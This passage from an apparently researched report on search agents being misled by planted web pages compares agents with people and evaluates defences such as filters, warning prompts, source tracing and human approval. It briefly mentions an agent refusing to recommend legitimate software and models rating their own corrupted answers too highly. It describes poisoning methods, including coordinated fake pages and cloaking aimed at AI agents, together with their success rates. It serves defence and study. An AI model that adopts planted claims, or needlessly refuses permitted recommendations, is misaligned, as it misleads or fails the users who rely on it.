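A fair test would give people and agents the same questions and planted pages. *Synthetic Web* comes closest. Shah and Ozgur used GPT-5 to create four fictional worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The events and organisations were invented, so neither people nor models could answer from memory.

Several articles supported the true answer to each question, but none contained all of it. For half of the runs, the researchers added one false article on the subject and put it at the top of the results for the first search. The agents could keep searching for up to 100 rounds, far more than they usually needed. The table shows how often people and the four stronger agents answered correctly.

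| | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

When the false article was present, GPT-5 lost 72% of its original accuracy, compared with about 5% for people. The agent barely searched more, averaging 6.6 searches and page views instead of 6.5. The models also stayed confident in their wrong answers.

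People used the same search tool and saw the same kind of results, and they didn't know whether a given question came with a false article. If the finding is representative, agents like these are much easier to mislead than people.

The comparison with people calls for caution. Shah and Ozgur included human participants mainly to check that the questions had findable answers. They describe the sample as small, and it came from only one of the four worlds. Participants also knew that the world was synthetic, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be during an ordinary web search.

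All the models came from OpenAI, and the newest was GPT-5, which is now several generations old. Even without the false article, GPT-5 got a third of the questions wrong. An agent that struggles to put an answer together from several pages may be especially likely to rely on a single page that seems to contain it. A newer agent that can answer the questions easily might be misled by the false article less often, but this is a guess.

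The 93% also looks surprisingly good next to the experiments on false news, in which people did worse after searching, but the tasks were different. In the synthetic worlds, several independent articles supported the truth and only one contradicted it, whereas people who searched about a false news story may have found nothing that contradicted the story. People may be good at spotting one false page when several honest ones contradict it, and much worse when none do. The participants in the synthetic worlds also had no political loyalties to the organisations they were reading about.

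*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) also compared people with agents, but studied manipulative web design instead of false information. Its 700 tasks included shopping and booking on websites with tricks such as pre-selected extras, fake countdowns and invented testimonials. On the 600 tasks the researchers generated, the tricks worked on people 31% of the time and on agents 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent. On the other 100, which came from real websites, the rates were 33% for people and 55% to 71% for agents.

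The gap between people and agents was largest for claims about what others were doing or buying, which influenced people 18% of the time and agents 60% to 94% of the time. This is probably the most relevant result, because an attacker who plants several reviews creates something close to a fake crowd of satisfied customers. People did no better than the best agent at noticing items that a website had quietly added to an order (people missed 55% and the agent missed 50%).

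More capable models were more vulnerable to these tricks, but Chen and colleagues found that cheaper models were more likely to recommend a planted product. Noticing a ticked box and doubting a review are different skills, so an agent's performance on one may not reliably predict its performance on the other.

Amani and colleagues found that the websites agents cited tended to be more popular than the websites in their search results overall. This preference should help against a page planted on an obscure personal website, but not against a comment planted on Reddit, one of the most popular sites in the world.

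The premise that agents judge sources no better than people therefore has fairly good support for models from 2025, but it is much less certain for the best current ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted product in the main tests by Chen and colleagues. A large group of people seems very unlikely to do as well, though nobody showed those pages to people.

### What a fair test would need

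No published study seems to have compared people and current agents from the first query to the final answer. *Synthetic Web* put the false article at the top of everyone's results, so it can't show whether agents' queries are more likely than people's to find such an article. A fuller test would add the planted pages to the search engine's index, let people and agents write their own queries, and record exposure and adoption separately. If agents were easier targets, the separate records would show whether the cause was how they search or what they believe.

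The test would need to give agents questions worded by many different people, with realistic conversation histories, because a single standard prompt would make the agents look more uniform than they are. It would also need to include well-covered topics as well as data voids, since both people and agents seem to depend heavily on how many good pages they can find. The participants should include professional researchers, crowd workers, and people who ask an agent first and then check its answer themselves, which is probably how many researchers already work.

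## What could reduce the risk

Most defences tested in published work try to keep planted text from reaching the agent or to stop the agent from relying on it. Few researchers have tried to make the agent's queries harder to predict, and there are reasons to doubt that this would help much.

### Less predictable queries

An agent could word its queries at random, but this would mainly hinder an attacker who had prepared a page for one exact query. If a Reddit thread comes up for six of ten likely wordings, an agent that picks one of the ten at random still retrieves it 60% of the time. Two ChatGPT runs on the same prompt already rarely send the same query, yet about half of the websites they cite are the same. Luo and colleagues conclude from earlier research that rewording queries is not a reliable defence, because well-made planted documents still turn up.

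Companies could also reveal less about what their agents search for. Microsoft could stop showing Copilot's queries, for example, but users and honest publishers would lose useful information, and an attacker could still test the product and look at the links it cites. Google's terms of service forbid automated queries, including those that check where a page ranks. This should hinder large-scale searches for recurring pages, but it probably won't deter many people who publish fake reviews.

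Agents could also put less of the user's information into their queries. Luo and colleagues describe a study with 1,001 research tasks in which the agents that performed better also included more context in their queries, and so revealed more about the user. Removing that context is good for privacy, but it might make targeting easier because an agent's queries for one user would look more like its queries for everyone else.

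Using several search engines would vary the pages an agent receives as well as the words it searches for, since engines rank different websites highly. The benefit depends on how the agent uses the results. Suppose a planted page appears in 60% of one engine's results for a topic and, independently, in 5% of another's. An agent that picks an engine at random receives the page 32.5% of the time. An agent that searches both receives it 62% of the time, slightly more often than with the first engine alone, but also receives more legitimate pages. If it keeps only the pages that both engines return, exposure drops to 3%, but it also loses every legitimate page that only one of them found.

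Requiring different types of source has a similar weakness, because an attacker can write them all. It prevents an agent from relying on one Reddit comment, but the most successful attacks in the tests by Chen and colleagues used a news article, an official page and a forum thread, all written by the attacker.

There seem to be no direct tests of either kind of variety. The closest evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who made a single unreliable page less successful by forcing GPT-4.1-mini to search more often. In a deep research set-up, going from three searches to nine cut the page's success rate from 59% to 46%. Longer lists of results also helped. This is close to a best case, because every later search returned only real results. Luo and colleagues cite research in which the success rate rose considerably when the attacker could add a coordinated page to every search.

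### Leaving out sites that anyone can edit

An agent can't repeat a planted Reddit comment if it never reads Reddit. Zhang and colleagues tested the downsides of blocking such platforms by running their 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Blocking those platforms stops their attack by definition, since the attack plants its text there.

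The average report drew on 10.2 pages instead of 12.5, because Co-STORM didn't search for replacements. A language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the mean grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

Zhang and colleagues think this understates the loss, because the grade mostly reflects how well the agent's language model puts a report together, and the model can write an equally polished one from fewer sources. Somebody trying to cancel an Xfinity contract may care less about polish than about what finally worked for another customer. The researchers also measured how much the sources differed in meaning. This fell from 0.604 to 0.585, but they say the measure doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about informal, first-person posts.

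They may well be right, but then their claim that blocking degrades the reports depends more on this argument than on their data. A better test would be to ask people with real problems which report helped them more.

Whether it makes sense for an agent to ignore forums probably depends on the topic. An agent might reasonably ignore them when researching unapproved drugs, because a bad recommendation can be dangerous, but still use them for topics such as restaurants, where forums are useful and a bad recommendation does little harm.

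A blocklist also covers only the sites on it. Outsiders can post on GitHub and Stack Overflow, hack an ordinary website or publish a new one. Some developers instead score sources by authority, for instance by counting links from other sites. Luo and colleagues point out that this fails when an attacker edits a page that already has a good score. They also mention a proposal to judge sources by how easily outsiders can add to them, which seems to address the problem more directly.

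### Spam rules for AI answers

Search engines can lower the rank of planted pages for every agent that uses their results. Google's spam policy now covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", and a site that breaks it may rank lower or disappear from results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google updated the policy on 15 May 2026 to clarify that its existing rules apply to AI answers.

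Google's enforcement against spam seems to have increased. *Prediction*, a search consultant's essay in Search Engine Journal, counts four Google spam updates in 2026 (March, June, August and September), compared with one in all of 2025.

The same consultant, Lily Ray, studied companies that publish "best of" lists and rank themselves first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports the results for 100 queries about business software. In 83% of cases where Google's AI answers cited such a list, they did not recommend the company that published it, so a company's list could support an answer that recommends its competitors.

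Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject because she advises companies that Google has penalised. The 83% figure also doesn't show what caused the omissions. Google may have adjusted its system, or the model may have detected that the list's author was selling the winning product. A planted review hides that connection, so it might be more effective.

Spam rules are also hard to apply to forums. Google restricts outside content posted to exploit a well-ranked site's reputation, but it exempts sites designed for public posts. A fake comment on Reddit still breaks the general ban on manipulation, but a search engine can't delete it, and ranking the whole thread lower would also make the honest comments harder to find.

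Google bans cloaking, which means showing search engines one page and people another. A site that shows search engines and people the same harmless page, but shows AI agents a false one, would be much harder for Google to catch.

### Warning banners for data voids

A search engine can also warn that its results are poor. Google has displayed a banner saying that the results for a query may not include reliable information. If an agent received such a warning, it could treat the results with more suspicion.

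Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, measured how often these banners appeared. They collected 1.4 million queries from social media posts that told readers to search for something, and sent them all to Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% produced a banner of any kind, nearly always one saying that few results matched the query. The banner about unreliable results appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third.

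Google seems to have dropped the warning banner in August 2024. Better results don't explain the change, because the average quality score of the websites it returned had risen only from 0.782 to 0.792 since the first round. One query about a conspiracy theory involving parasitic lizards still returned mostly the same sites, but without the warning.

The banner was inconsistent even while it existed. The researchers repeated 301 of the queries every few hours, and on average 3.2% of those with a banner had lost it by the next check. The banner also never appeared when a query restricted the search to one website, even if that website was unreliable.

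Robertson and colleagues trained a model to recognise search results like those that had received Google's banner. It flagged 29 to 58 times as many queries as Google had. A simpler rule, based only on the average quality of the websites, flagged a similar number, between 0.63% and 0.83% of all queries. Showing the banner on more queries therefore looks technically feasible, though the model learned from Google's choices and may miss the same kinds of results that Google missed.

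*LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes that search engines pass their warnings about search results on to chatbots, and notes that little is known about whether any already do. This would take little work, but it would need adjusting for agents. Longer queries were more likely to trigger the banner about poor matches, and agents write long queries, so they might receive that warning too often for it to be useful.

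### Filling the gaps

The same audit proposes that search companies work with news organisations to fill data voids before others do. This may help. In the simulated web that Yu and colleagues built, adding refutations made agents less likely to believe invented claims, though agents often believed them anyway.

It is hard to know which gaps to fill. Reporters can't write about every false story on a network that publishes millions of pages a year, and an attacker can easily make up a new term. Filling a gap makes most sense when people are already searching for the topic, as they were with coronavirus and the Dettol label. Search companies are best placed to notice these cases because they see both the queries and the quality of the results.

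### Filters for planted text

If a planted page reaches the agent, software could try to remove it before the agent reads it. Zhang and colleagues tested filters that measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts each successive word. Such filters can catch some older attacks, which used strings of garbled words to fool a search system.

The researchers compared 300 ordinary snippets from public forums and similar sites with 300 that had planted text at the end. They scored each filter by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The three filters scored 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675.

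Even those scores overstate how well perplexity filtering would work, because they count fluent text as suspicious, while a normal filter removes clumsy text. The planted snippets were more fluent than the ordinary ones because a language model wrote them, and Reddit users write less smoothly. A normal filter would therefore remove honest comments and keep the advertisement. Reversing the filter wouldn't help much, since it would also remove well-written honest comments, and an attacker could add a few typos to get past it.

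A language model could read each snippet and judge whether it looks manipulative. Zhang and colleagues estimated that checking only user-generated pages would increase an agent's language model calls by 7% to 11%, and that checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They did not estimate how accurate these checks would be.

Dong and colleagues tested a filter of this kind, using GPT-4.1-mini. It caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the attack success rate. The researchers read its explanations and found that it mostly caught pages that were barely disguised as genuine, so a careful attacker would probably evade it more often.

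Reminding the agent that some websites are unreliable had little effect, even though GPT-4.1-mini could identify many of those websites when that was its only task. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) similarly reports that language models could spot invented statistics in isolation, but gave statistically impossible figures the same weight as valid ones when they had to combine several sources. A checklist of the exact checks to perform made the models treat everything as suspect. These results favour a separate checking step over more instructions for the agent that writes the answer.

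### Checking the finished answer

Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation by comparing each poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, but the planted recommendations did not make the reports look unusual. For Co-STORM, the poisoned and clean reports had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.723 among clean reports from the same topic cluster. The other two agents showed the same pattern.

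The comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because the clean reports answered different questions and so were likely to differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. But the method would probably still fail, since the attack changes only a sentence or two.

One could compare only the product names that two reports recommend and flag any name that appears in just one. But even when planted pages have affected neither report, two reports on the same prompt can share so few names that this check would flag nearly all of them.

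Asking another model whether the answer is credible looks more promising. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini rate answers from 0 to 1 without telling it that there might have been an attack. Answers that recommended a planted product averaged 0.39, and answers from failed attacks averaged 0.79. Models rated their own answers much higher than the outside model did. On consumer technology questions, they gave their own corrupted answers 0.61 on average, while the outside model gave the same answers 0.30.

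The outside model may have marked those answers down partly because it didn't recognize the products. If so, it would also mark down honest answers about small or new companies. The study didn't include such answers for comparison.

### Telling the agent to be careful

Developers can add a warning to the agent's instructions, which takes almost no effort. Chen and colleagues wrote one that ranked types of evidence, required two or three independent sources for a claim and told the agent to treat web content as potentially hostile. They tested it on three of the more vulnerable models, and also tested those models inside the OpenClaw assistant without the warning. The table shows how often the agents recommended the planted product.

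| Model | Basic set-up | With the warning | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped all three models, but the most vulnerable one improved least. OpenClaw helped two of them but made Gemini 3 Flash much easier to persuade with a false authority, even though the other five kinds of attack on it became slightly less successful on average. The researchers didn't find out which part of OpenClaw was responsible. A developer who adopts a defence because it worked on another model could make their own model easier to manipulate.

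An attacker can supply three pages that look independent, so asking for two or three independent sources is sensible but may not be enough. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested this by keeping the number of false pages constant and changing only how they were presented. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, the ten agents became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the false pages supported one another. Defensive instructions made the agents check more, but rarely led them to give up a claim they had already accepted.

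Luo and colleagues found the same limits in defenses against their own attack, which plants a made-up criterion for comparing products. Across 3,520 test runs, the attacker's product came first in 16% to 28% of reports. Neither scanning for hidden commands nor tying the agent's later searches to the user's original question helped. Telling the agent to verify what it read made the reports less useful.

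### Tracing sources to a common origin

An agent should count three pages by the same author as one source. Chen and colleagues argue that agents need to check whether pages share an author, because attackers exploit apparent agreement between pages. Their paper doesn't test a way to check this.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system that, when one source cites another, retrieves the cited source and checks whether it supports the claim. The system then rates how independent the sources are, based on shared authors, shared institutions and citation links, and gives less weight to those that seem connected.

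Counting connected pages as one source could work well against planted pages that cite one another, because the citations that make them persuasive would also reveal that they are connected. It should also help with the Pravda network, whose many domains could count as a single publisher.

It would do less against three pages with different invented authors and no links between them, the most successful kind against Gemini 3 Flash. An agent could look for other signs, such as similar phrasing or websites that appeared in the same week, but honest pages about a new product also tend to appear in the same week.

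Luo and colleagues tested a related defence called provenance tagging, which tracks where the agent's material came from. Unlike the instruction to verify, it did not make the reports worse. An attacker could get around it by spreading the bait over several websites, but that takes more work than planting one page.

### Declining to answer

An agent could decline to answer in a data void, but how much this helps depends heavily on the rule for when to decline. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) proposes one for groups of AI agents that debate a question and then write a joint conclusion. The system publishes the conclusion only if it scores at least 0.95 for grounding in the sources, and otherwise reports that the agents disagree. This helps when agents persuade one another of a claim that no source supports. It wouldn't stop an agent from repeating a planted page, because the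 page does support the false claim. To prevent that, the rule would have to count independent sources.

A rule against answering from a single source would reject a lot of honest information. Suppose 1,000 questions each lead to a single source, and 20 of those sources are planted. An agent that always declines avoids 20 false answers and withholds 980 good ones. That might be worthwhile for questions about injectable drugs, but not for the opening hours of village shops. Agents do withhold good answers in practice, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to recommend legitimate software.

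An agent could give the answer and say how little evidence supports it, for example that the claim comes from one website and that it found no other coverage. This tells the user why to be careful without withholding the answer. It's unclear how many users would act on such a note, though it would have been hard to read Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking the same way if it had begun with "according to Thomas Germain".

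### Letting a person approve the action

A more general safeguard is to let the agent only read, while a person approves anything with serious consequences, such as a payment or an installation. This limits direct harm, because an agent that can't send data or run programs can't hand over a secret key or install a fake add-on, whatever instructions a web page contains. Waiting for approval causes delays, and the user has to do some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

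But research agents mostly read, and Luo and colleagues argue that these agents do harm mainly through their reports. A person who approves a purchase because of a corrupted report is approving the attacker's choice. Dong and colleagues mention a case in which ChatGPT ran nothing itself but gave a developer code from an unreliable GitHub page. When the developer used the code, it exposed their private key, and they lost about $2,500.

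Asking users to approve an agent's actions helps most when the mistake is visible in the action. A user who asked for a summary of an article will probably notice a request to send $500 to a stranger. But a request to buy a particular supplement looks normal if the user asked for a supplement and the agent's report gives reasons why that one is best.

Citations also give the approver little protection. A long report may contain dozens, and Luo and colleagues think readers are unlikely to check any given one. If the approver opens the right link, the planted page will match what the report said. Automatic citation checks have the same weakness, because they test whether the source supports the claim, not whether the source is trustworthy.

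The approver could search again, but may find the same pages. In the experiments described in the previous section, searching made people more likely to believe false news. Using a second AI system may not prevent this either. In a study that Kylan Rutherford discusses in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Perplexity generally did better than Google in data voids but still sometimes increased people's belief in false information.

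An approver adds more protection by checking the recommendation against information that the attacker couldn't have planted, such as a pharmacist's advice or a professional register that the approver already knows. The approval screen could also show details that the report leaves out, including how many separate publishers support the recommendation and whether strangers can edit their pages. No study seems to have tested whether showing these details would lead people to reject more false recommendations. Asking for approval too often might weaken the protection, since someone who has to approve fifty actions a day will probably stop reading the requests.
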